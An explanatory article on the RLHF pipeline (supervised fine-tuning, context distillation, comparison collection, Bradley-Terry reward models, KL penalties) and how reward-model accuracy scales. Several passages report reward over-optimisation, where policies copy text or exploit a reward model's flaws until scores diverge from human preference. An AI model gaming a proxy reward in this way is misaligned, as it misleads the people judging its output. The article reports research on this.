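# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the three-stage pipeline and how it scales

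## The three stages and where they came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly to turn large language models into assistants. Before RLHF, they pretrain the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. RLHF then usually has three stages. First, the developers prepare a starting model that answers requests in roughly the right manner. Second, they collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a score. Third, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes outputs with a high reward more probable, using the reward model's score as the reward.

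Two papers, neither of which introduced the three stages, are the usual references for how the method scales. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained assistants of many sizes and reported how each part of the process scaled. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far a developer can raise a reward model's score before real quality starts to fall.

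### Why ask people to compare

Predicting text and answering a request are different skills. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same kind (Fortune, 2022). That is a sensible prediction, since such a line on a web page could easily open a list of similar ones, but it doesn't answer the request. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, drew the same distinction between guessing the next word and doing the task a user wants done in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had trained with RLHF, the default for its paying customers (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

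A hand-written formula can miss much of what makes an answer good. For the moon prompt, it might reward short words, limit sentence length and require a mention of astronauts, but a response could meet all three criteria and still be false or very dull. Summarisation researchers had such a formula, ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how often ROUGE agreed with human judges on which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 57% of the time on pairs from models trained by imitation. On pairs from a model trained on human feedback, whose summaries were better, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

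The other obvious approach is to pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. This helps, and many pipelines begin with it. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that an imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pulls the model towards the poor examples as well as the good ones. People also have to write the examples, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Sometimes they cannot produce an example at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, where a person can recognise the right movement but not demonstrate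 it.

RLHF only requires people to recognize which response is better. It asks for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people are bad at scoring consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues encountered this problem in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores. In their runs, the language model wrote two million responses during reinforcement learning, while people supplied at most about 60,000 labels. Because people can't judge that many responses, a reward model scores them instead.

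### One prompt through the pipeline

Most later descriptions of the pipeline copy the version in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The moon prompt would pass through it like this.

A labeller writes a good answer to the prompt. OpenAI collected such demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is the starting model, which responds to the moon prompt by attempting an explanation instead of listing more requests.

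Next the starting model writes several responses to the same prompt. Suppose response A is "Three astronauts flew to the Moon in a very big rocket. Two of them walked on it, and then they all came home", and response B is "Apollo 11 entered lunar orbit on 19 July 1969 and the lunar module separated the following day". Both are true, but a labeller picks A as the better answer for a six-year-old. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For example, it might score A at 1.5 and B at 0.5.

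In the last stage, the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes a new response to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, without any human labels, since no person reads these responses. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. The developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

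### The Bradley-Terry rule

A label says which response won. A reward model gives scores. The link between the two is a rule from statistics that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. The scores above differ by 1, so the rule predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts who will win. Bai and colleagues put one point of reward-model score at about 174 Elo points. To train the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this rule.

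The rule uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores from two reward models are not comparable until they are put on a common scale. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could also be shifted by a different amount and still fit the data equally well. The data do not determine whether a good answer about the Moon should score above a good answer about tax law.

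The rule also makes a fairly strong assumption about people. It gives every response a single score, and the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, and no set of scores can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule also cannot distinguish doubt from disagreement. A gap of 1 may mean that each labeller would choose A about three times in four, or that about three-quarters of labellers would always choose A and the rest never would. For a very large gap, the rule predicts near certainty, though people make mistakes at some steady rate even on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

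### KL divergence and the distance d

Anyone training a policy against a reward model also needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting model and ln is the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats. The formula takes responses drawn from the trained policy and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become.

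Suppose A and B are the only two answers to the moon prompt, the starting model gives each a 50% probability, and training moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The distance d is its square root, about 0.61. The last column below assumes, as before, that A scores one point more than B.

| Probability of A / B | KL (nats) | d | Rise in average score |
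|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.082 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.368 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.637 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The first few rows show why the square root is useful. Doubling the shift from 10 percentage points to 20 roughly quadruples the KL divergence but only doubles the average score. The score therefore rises almost linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence, by about 0.7 points per unit early on and still 0.66 at 90/10. Bai and colleagues saw a similar near-linear rise through much of their real training runs and explained it in the same way. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had optimised the starting model for reward and so there is no reason for it to be at a peak. Gao and colleagues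 adopted the square root and called it d.

Real divergences are much larger than the toy ones because a response has many tokens and the divergence accumulates along it. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats when their model was adding only 24 tokens to a passage of fiction. Bai and colleagues typically stayed under 100 nats, a d below 10. Stiennon and colleagues show a badly over-trained summariser that had reached 250 nats, a d of nearly 16.

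None of these figures measures whether the policy improved. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and Gao and colleagues warn that KL is a poor measure for comparing training methods because they use it so differently.

### Who contributed which part

The recipe took about five years to reach its InstructGPT form, and much of it was the work of the same people. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers in the main line, from 2017 to 2022. Dario Amodei co-wrote the first three and the Anthropic paper.

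Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots and used no language model. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network was trained to fit scores to those choices using the Bradley-Terry rule, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the scores. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which are hard to specify with a handwritten reward, using 900 comparisons and in under an hour. Their paper describes its basic approach as the same as that of Akrour and colleagues in 2012 and 2014, and claims to have scaled it up to deep reinforcement learning.

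Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers chose the best of four texts, and PPO trained the policy with a KL penalty, an idea they credit to Jaques and colleagues. On continuing stories in a given style, 5,000 human choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well because the policy learned to copy, lifting whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The main summarisation runs had no demonstration stage, but they also tried reinforcement learning on top of a supervised model, and the resulting policy copied far less but made more factual mistakes. Böhm and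 colleagues were also training a summariser on a learned reward at about the same time.

Starting with supervised training became standard with Stiennon and colleagues, who fine-tuned models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries before starting what they call three steps: collecting comparisons, training a reward model, and running PPO. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

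Ouyang and colleagues say they follow these two papers. They widened the task from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask, and labellers preferred their 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also renumbered the steps. Demonstrations and SFT, previously a preliminary, became step 1; comparisons and the reward model merged into step 2; PPO remained step 3. This is what people mean by "the three stages", though counts still vary. Liu and colleagues credit the three-stage pipeline to InstructGPT but use "two-stage RLHF" for the reward model and the reinforcement learning alone.

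Bai and colleagues published about a month after the InstructGPT paper, but their pipeline had no supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. They started from a context-distilled model, meaning that they had trained it to behave without a prompt as it would with one. They regard this as closer to prompting than to a training stage. In their view, the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training the reward model (which they call a "preference model") and reinforcement learning. The common summary of RLHF as "SFT, then a reward model, then PPO" therefore fits OpenAI's assistant but not Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues also added a second set of comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, and retrained the reward model and the policy on fresh data roughly every week.

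Gao and colleagues, by contrast, kept the InstructGPT set-up, including its demonstrations, but replaced the human judge with a large reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries improve and then get worse as they trained harder against a reward model, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Measuring that rise and fall accurately takes more human labels than researchers wanted to pay for. Using a model as the judge made true quality cheap to measure at every point of training. Researchers still use this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and it also uses a model to judge true quality. It plots its results against the square root of the KL divergence and fits Gao and colleagues' curve to them.

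## Preparing the starting model

A developer can begin reinforcement learning from the raw pretrained model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their main summarisation runs. For a general assistant, this wastes most of the labelling. Suppose 5% of the raw model's responses to the moon prompt are real attempts at an explanation and the rest are lists of similar requests. If labellers compare responses in pairs, only one pair in 400 will contain two attempts. About one pair in ten will contain an attempt and a non-answer, which teaches the reward model that answering is better than not answering. In the rest, the labeller has to choose between two non-answers. If the share of real attempts rises to 80%, 64% of pairs compare two explanations, and the reward model can start to learn what makes an explanation good.

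Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy writes. A pretrained model may not even write in the dialogue format that a chat assistant needs. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic thought their pretrained models would be unlikely to keep to a dialogue at all without a prompt (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021).

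The starting model is also the reference for the KL divergence penalty, which keeps the policy near that model's default behaviour. It therefore helps if the starting model already answers prompts rather than producing plausible web text.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, next-token prediction, on examples of the wanted behaviour. For a prompt x and a demonstration of T tokens, the loss is

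L = −(1/T) × the sum, over t from 1 to T, of ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model reads the prompt, but usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. If a demonstration begins "Three astronauts flew", and the model gives those words probabilities of 10%, 50% and 80%, their losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, an average of 1.07 (treating each word as one token). Training adjusts the model to lower that average.

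The 13,000 or so training prompts behind InstructGPT involved less human writing than you might expect from their number. Labellers wrote 11,295 of them, and customers supplied 1,430. Early in the project, labellers wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and Ouyang and colleagues made multiple training items from each of these instructions by sampling different sets of examples. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens on labellers' prompts and 88 on customers'. The training and validation sets together contain roughly 620,000 tokens of demonstrations.

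The SFT model still beat models trained on far larger public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred the resulting models to the SFT model only about 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. The researchers attribute this partly to the public datasets' emphasis on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, when customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

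### Which checkpoint to keep

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the developer has to pick one. The standard rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out demonstrations (the validation loss) begins to rise, since a rise means the model is overfitting to its training examples. The validation loss of InstructGPT's SFT models began to rise after one epoch (a single pass through the data), but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 epochs because further training kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings. They chose the final checkpoint by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

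The two measures can diverge. Suppose, for example, that there are two good ways to open an answer to the moon prompt, labellers use them equally often, and the only bad option is to write another request.

| | "Three astronauts…" | "In 1969…" | Another request | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one epoch | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.92 |
| After many epochs | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.32 |

The later model is worse at predicting which opening a labeller will use, and its log loss is high whenever the labeller uses the one it assigns a probability of 8%. But it writes a bad response 2% of the time instead of 20%. Validation loss measures how probable the model found the labeller's exact words, while a user sees only what the model writes. A developer who wants the best finished assistant should therefore judge checkpoints by sampling responses from them and scoring those responses.

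Using a reward model to judge checkpoints introduces that model's mistakes. But choosing among only a few checkpoints leaves little room to exploit them, and in this case human ratings moved in the same direction as the reward model's scores. The stages are also less separate than the usual diagram shows, because OpenAI needed a working reward model before it could choose its SFT model.

Most summaries of the InstructGPT recipe leave out that Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate SFT model to start reinforcement learning, rather than using the 16-epoch one. They trained it for only 2 epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data, which they found helpful for PPO. They chose its learning rate (the size of the training steps) for low validation loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text, although they had rejected validation loss as the measure for the finished SFT model. They also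 used this 2-epoch model as the reference for KL. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned all their initial policies for 2 epochs on the same demonstrations, which is therefore close to what OpenAI did before PPO.

The table suggests a reason why the best SFT model might not be the best starting model. After many epochs, the model rarely produces one of the two good openings. Suppose labellers prefer that opening, "In 1969…", and reinforcement learning moves the policy to 5% for the first opening, 90% for the second and 5% for another request. The KL divergence of this final policy is 0.56 nats from the one-epoch model and 2.08 nats from the heavily trained one. Starting from the heavily trained model, a KL penalty would be nearly four times as large, and PPO would have fewer samples of the better opening to learn from. KL figures from runs with different starting models are therefore not directly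 comparable.

### Context distillation

Anthropic's alternative began with a prompt. Askell and colleagues put together 14 conversations, about 4,600 words, between people and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. A large pretrained model tends to answer in the same manner when this text comes before a user's question. This requires no training, but in every conversation the prompt takes up thousands of tokens of the model's limited context and adds computation.

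Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves would be a poor way to get rid of the prompt, because the dataset is tiny and training on a text has a different effect from conditioning on it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of numbers. A model given 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63 as context will assign a very high probability to 64. Fine-tuning a model on that list will make it more likely to produce similar lists, but it won't assign a high probability to 64 at the start of a new document.

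Context distillation trains the unprompted model to make the predictions that the prompted model would make:

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model being trained, which is never given C. Bai and colleagues did this as follows.

1. They placed the prompt in front of many pieces of text. Half came from the pretraining data. The other half came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with the question recast as the human's turn and a top-rated answer as the assistant's.
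2. They ran a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters over all of this. For each token after the prompt, they stored the 50 most probable candidates and their log-probabilities.
3. They removed the prompt and trained models of every size to match the stored predictions. The loss at each token was the KL divergence over 51 categories, with the last one covering all the remaining candidates together.

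The process used 350 million tokens, more than 500 times as many as OpenAI's demonstrations contained, and people wrote almost none of them. When the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on its own prompted predictions, the loss fell very low. The task was harder for smaller models, which had to imitate a larger model as well as reproduce the prompt's effect.

SFT is the limiting case of this loss in which the target puts 100% of the probability on the token the labeller wrote. A distillation target also includes the probabilities that the prompted model gave to other tokens. If the prompted model splits its probability between "Three astronauts" and "In 1969", the distilled model minimises its loss by splitting it the same way.

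Distillation loses a little quality. Askell and colleagues found that people preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, a gap of roughly 20 Elo points. That seems a small loss in exchange for a model that needs no prompt.

A more serious limitation is that distillation trains the model to match its own pretrained behaviour under a particular prompt, so it can make that behaviour the default but can't add behaviour the prompt doesn't bring out. If the prompted model invents facts about the lunar module, the distilled model will learn to invent them too. For skills the model already has, a prompt can be surprisingly effective. Bai and colleagues gave their code-trained models a prompt that included a couple of coding examples, and it raised scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval by more than RLHF did on many of the measures they reported.

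### Demonstrations or a prompt

Context distillation costs much less than collecting demonstrations. Someone has to write only 14 good conversations, which they can revise in an afternoon, instead of thousands of answers. Demonstrations also need capable writers. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on how well they responded to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

Demonstrations seem to produce a better assistant than prompting does, before any reinforcement learning. Labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' evaluations ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt, then the SFT model, then the models trained with PPO. The test is slightly unfair to prompting, because the prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and it was much shorter than Anthropic's. Even so, it closed roughly half the gap between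 plain GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT model. That model had a win rate of 85% against plain GPT-3 and 71% against prompted GPT-3, which under the Bradley-Terry rule are gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9 points.

The two routes also pass on different mistakes. SFT passes on the labellers' weaker examples, as Stiennon and colleagues pointed out. It also passes on their priorities. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Skilled writers are not an upper limit on quality. Bai and colleagues hired professionals to write both sides of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the best RLHF model to these writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution against reading much into that figure. A distilled model avoids the labellers' errors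 but keeps those of the pretrained model, which may well be worse.

Judging from how the losses work, distillation should leave the starting model with more varied responses. Bai and colleagues observed that RLHF tends to reduce this variety, and they worried that this would limit the diversity of any new comparisons they collected from the model. A starting model that has already settled on one way of answering makes the problem worse. However, neither 2022 team compared the two routes with the later stages held constant, so their papers can't show which one leads to the better final assistant.

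### What carries over into the later stages

The starting model usually generates the responses in the first comparisons, so the reward model learns to judge that model's kind of response. At the beginning of Anthropic's project, the distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available, and crowdworkers labelled 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of its output. Much smaller policies were then trained against reward models whose training data included very little text like theirs. Bai and colleagues found the smaller policies harder to keep stable and suspected that this mismatch was the cause, but even policies less than a fiftieth the size of the 52-billion-parameter model improved.

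The reward model's starting weights seem to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results whether they started from plain GPT-3, the SFT model or a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks.

Much of the starting model survives in the trained policy. Bai and colleagues found that when they plotted reward against d, policies of different sizes improved along roughly parallel lines, which would mean that a lead at the start persists, although Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from optimisation. Biases persist too. Bai and colleagues measured how strongly their models associated 76 occupations with men or women, and the scores before and after RLHF were very strongly correlated. The RLHF models behaved much like the distilled ones sampled at a temperature of about 0.6, which makes already probable words more probable. On this measure, reinforcement learning mostly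 strengthened the model's existing tendencies. A developer can't rely on the later stages to remove a fault in the starting model unless labellers will also notice it and mark it down.

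## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

During reinforcement learning, the policy learns about quality only from the reward model, which learned it from comparisons. The policy therefore depends on who made the comparisons, what they were asked, and which of their choices the developers discarded.

### Anthropic's chats

Crowdworkers at Anthropic asked the model for help with any task that can be done in text. At each turn, they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. In a separate version of the task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two, which caused problems later in training.

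Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Discarding them removes many noisy labels, but also the evidence that some responses are about equally good. It probably also makes the reward model look more accurate than it would on arbitrary pairs.

The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices may well learn to score a response with a made-up link higher than one with no link.

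Anthropic recruited most of its workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at one point about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also be good judges of responses. They did not filter workers by how often their labels agreed with other people's.

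The data came in three tranches, each from better models than the last.

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Context-distilled model, usually the best of 16 attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

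Rejection sampling here is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the language model. The language model generates n responses, and a reward model trained on the base tranche selects the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues call the first two tranches together the "static" dataset, and most of their experiments use its 140,000 comparisons.

### OpenAI's rankings

InstructGPT's labellers saw a prompt and several responses. They rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, and then ranked the whole set. Ouyang and colleagues gave them 4 to 9 responses to rank for each of about 33,000 training prompts. Customers had written roughly 26,600 of these prompts, and labellers had written the other 6,600.

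Ranking K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Across all the prompts, that comes to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. OpenAI encouraged labellers to mark ties, then left them out of training.

These totals make the OpenAI dataset look larger than it is. If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D, the three comparisons between neighbours (A over B, B over C, C over D) already imply the other three. With nine responses, eight comparisons imply the other 28. Anthropic's workers saw a new pair of responses for each choice, so a comparison in that dataset carries more independent information. OpenAI chose ranking because it is quick.

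### How often people agree

Two people picking at random would agree on half of all pairs. The published agreement rates are all well above that, but they measure different things.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| InstructGPT's training labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers with each other | 77.3% |
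| Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project with each other | 73% |

The held-out labellers were people whose choices OpenAI never used for training. Only Anthropic's figure compares two different groups, one of which had little guidance on what to look for. OpenAI trained its labellers, wrote detailed instructions for them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also screened the training labellers partly on whether their rankings agreed with the researchers'. Screening can't be the main reason for their higher agreement, though, because the held-out labellers took no screening test and agreed with each other more often than the training labellers did. Anthropic's 63% may also be a little low, because it comes from about 320 test comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample. Their reward model did several points worse on these than on the full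 test set.

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine that limit. Suppose that on every pair each labeller independently has an 84% chance of picking the more popular response. Two labellers will agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, while a reward model that always picks the popular response will match 84% of the labels. If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and effectively toss a coin on the rest, they still agree about 73% of the time, but no reward model can match more than about 73% of their labels. So when labellers agree 73% of the time, a reward model with an accuracy in the low seventies could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

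In the first case, a reward model can also be more accurate than the individuals whose comparisons trained it, because it averages out their separate mistakes. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's data, where the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though its human feedback came from crowdworkers.

A reward model might learn only the habits of particular labellers. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. Most of what the model learned therefore applied to new labellers, although they had received the same instructions and passed the same screening.

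### From language model to reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model builds up a long list of numbers representing the text so far, and its last layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and add one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues write the score as

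r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is the list of numbers at the end of the response, and η is a list of weights of the same length. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model, φ has 4,096 entries. If φ were fixed, finding η would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so φ changes too. Bai and colleagues add a special token to mark the end of the text and take the score there. Their reward model has the whole conversation as input, but it learns to judge only the last response.

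The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry rule gives to the labeller's actual choice:

L = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the labeller picks response A, about the three astronauts, over response B, about lunar orbit. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. If it scores B one point above A, the loss is ln(1 + e) = 1.31.

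| Score of chosen minus rejected | Probability given to the labeller's choice | Loss | Push towards a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a single comparison pushes the two scores apart. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the model, and confident mistakes change it the most, so a mislabelled pair can do a fair amount of damage.

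The loss also discourages overconfidence. If 73% of labellers prefer A, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58. The average loss is 0.69 with no gap and 0.86 with a gap of 3. It is lowest when the probability implied by the gap equals the share of labellers who prefer A, here at a gap of about 1.

### Why one prompt's pairs stay together

In OpenAI's rankings, nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If the developer shuffles these pairs into the full dataset, the model is updated on each response eight times in a single pass, which gives it eight chances to memorise that text as good or bad. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted within one pass when trained this way.

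They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that the pairs contribute to the same update. This also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine responses only once to evaluate all 36 pairs. They averaged the loss over those pairs. Without this averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. Each batch contained 64 prompts, and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons.

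Even with this arrangement, training for more than one epoch quickly led to overfitting, so OpenAI trained for only one, as did Bai and colleagues. But one epoch does not always seem to be best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 18 combinations of base model and dataset, and eight of those combinations gave their best result after two epochs.

### Preference model pretraining

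Collecting human comparisons is expensive, but the internet already contains many rough judgements that people made for free. Anthropic used these in an extra phase, called preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. Askell and colleagues had introduced this phase in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It uses pairs of better and worse texts from StackExchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. There are typically millions of these pairs, compared with the thousands or tens of thousands that people label for a particular purpose.

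The obvious way to use a pair in which A beats B is to train the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues found it better to make two new comparisons out of each pair:

- A with the label GOOD should score above A with the label BAD.
- B with the label BAD should score above B with the label GOOD.

The model then learns to tell good text from bad without learning a detailed ranking. This version improved later accuracy over the plain ranking by about 5 percentage points with 500 human-labelled pairs, and by about 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that popularity on Reddit ranks texts differently from how the developer eventually wants them ranked, so a model that has learned Reddit's order in detail has to unlearn it first. An experiment on synthetic data seemed to support this.

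Pretraining on preferences helped most when human labels were scarce and the model was large. Averaged across tests on summaries, common sense and ethics, it gave a clear gain at 500 pairs for models above about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs the large models still benefited, though less. Bai and colleagues pretrained all their reward models this way, but their static dataset had 140,000 comparisons, so the pretraining probably saved them less data than these early tests suggest. But Askell and colleagues found that it often raised final accuracy too.

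Comparisons help more on some tasks than on others. Askell and colleagues also tested preference modelling against imitating the good example in each pair. Preference modelling did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two methods performed about the same on pass-or-fail tasks, such as whether code passes its tests.

*WorldPM* (2025) takes the idea much further, testing whether preference pretraining follows scaling laws as ordinary language modelling does. Its researchers collected preferences from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and chose StackExchange as the most representative source. They then fine-tuned on human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. On tests with deliberate errors, or with well-written answers that were irrelevant or incomplete, the loss fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of scale cut it by about the same percentage.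 On tests with objectively correct answers, larger models improved in the same way on more benchmarks, while smaller ones improved little or not at all. This fits the earlier finding that only models above a certain size gain much from the extra phase.

### How accuracy scales

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size. For the helpfulness data alone, they fitted

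accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Taking the logarithm as the natural one, the 52-billion-parameter model should be about 71.5% accurate after 80,000 comparisons. Doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and so does quadrupling the size of the model. Going all the way from 13 million parameters to 52 billion, a factor of 4,000, adds only about 6 points.

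Bai and colleagues ask whether to spend money on labels or on a larger model, and the formula gives a rough answer. Doubling a dataset of 80,000 judgements means paying once for 80,000 more, while quadrupling the model's size means paying for more computation every time it scores a response, which it does a great many times during reinforcement learning. But the fit shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond its data. Accuracy can't rise in a straight line forever, because labellers disagree. The data trend also comes from following each model through a single epoch rather than from training separate models on datasets of different sizes.

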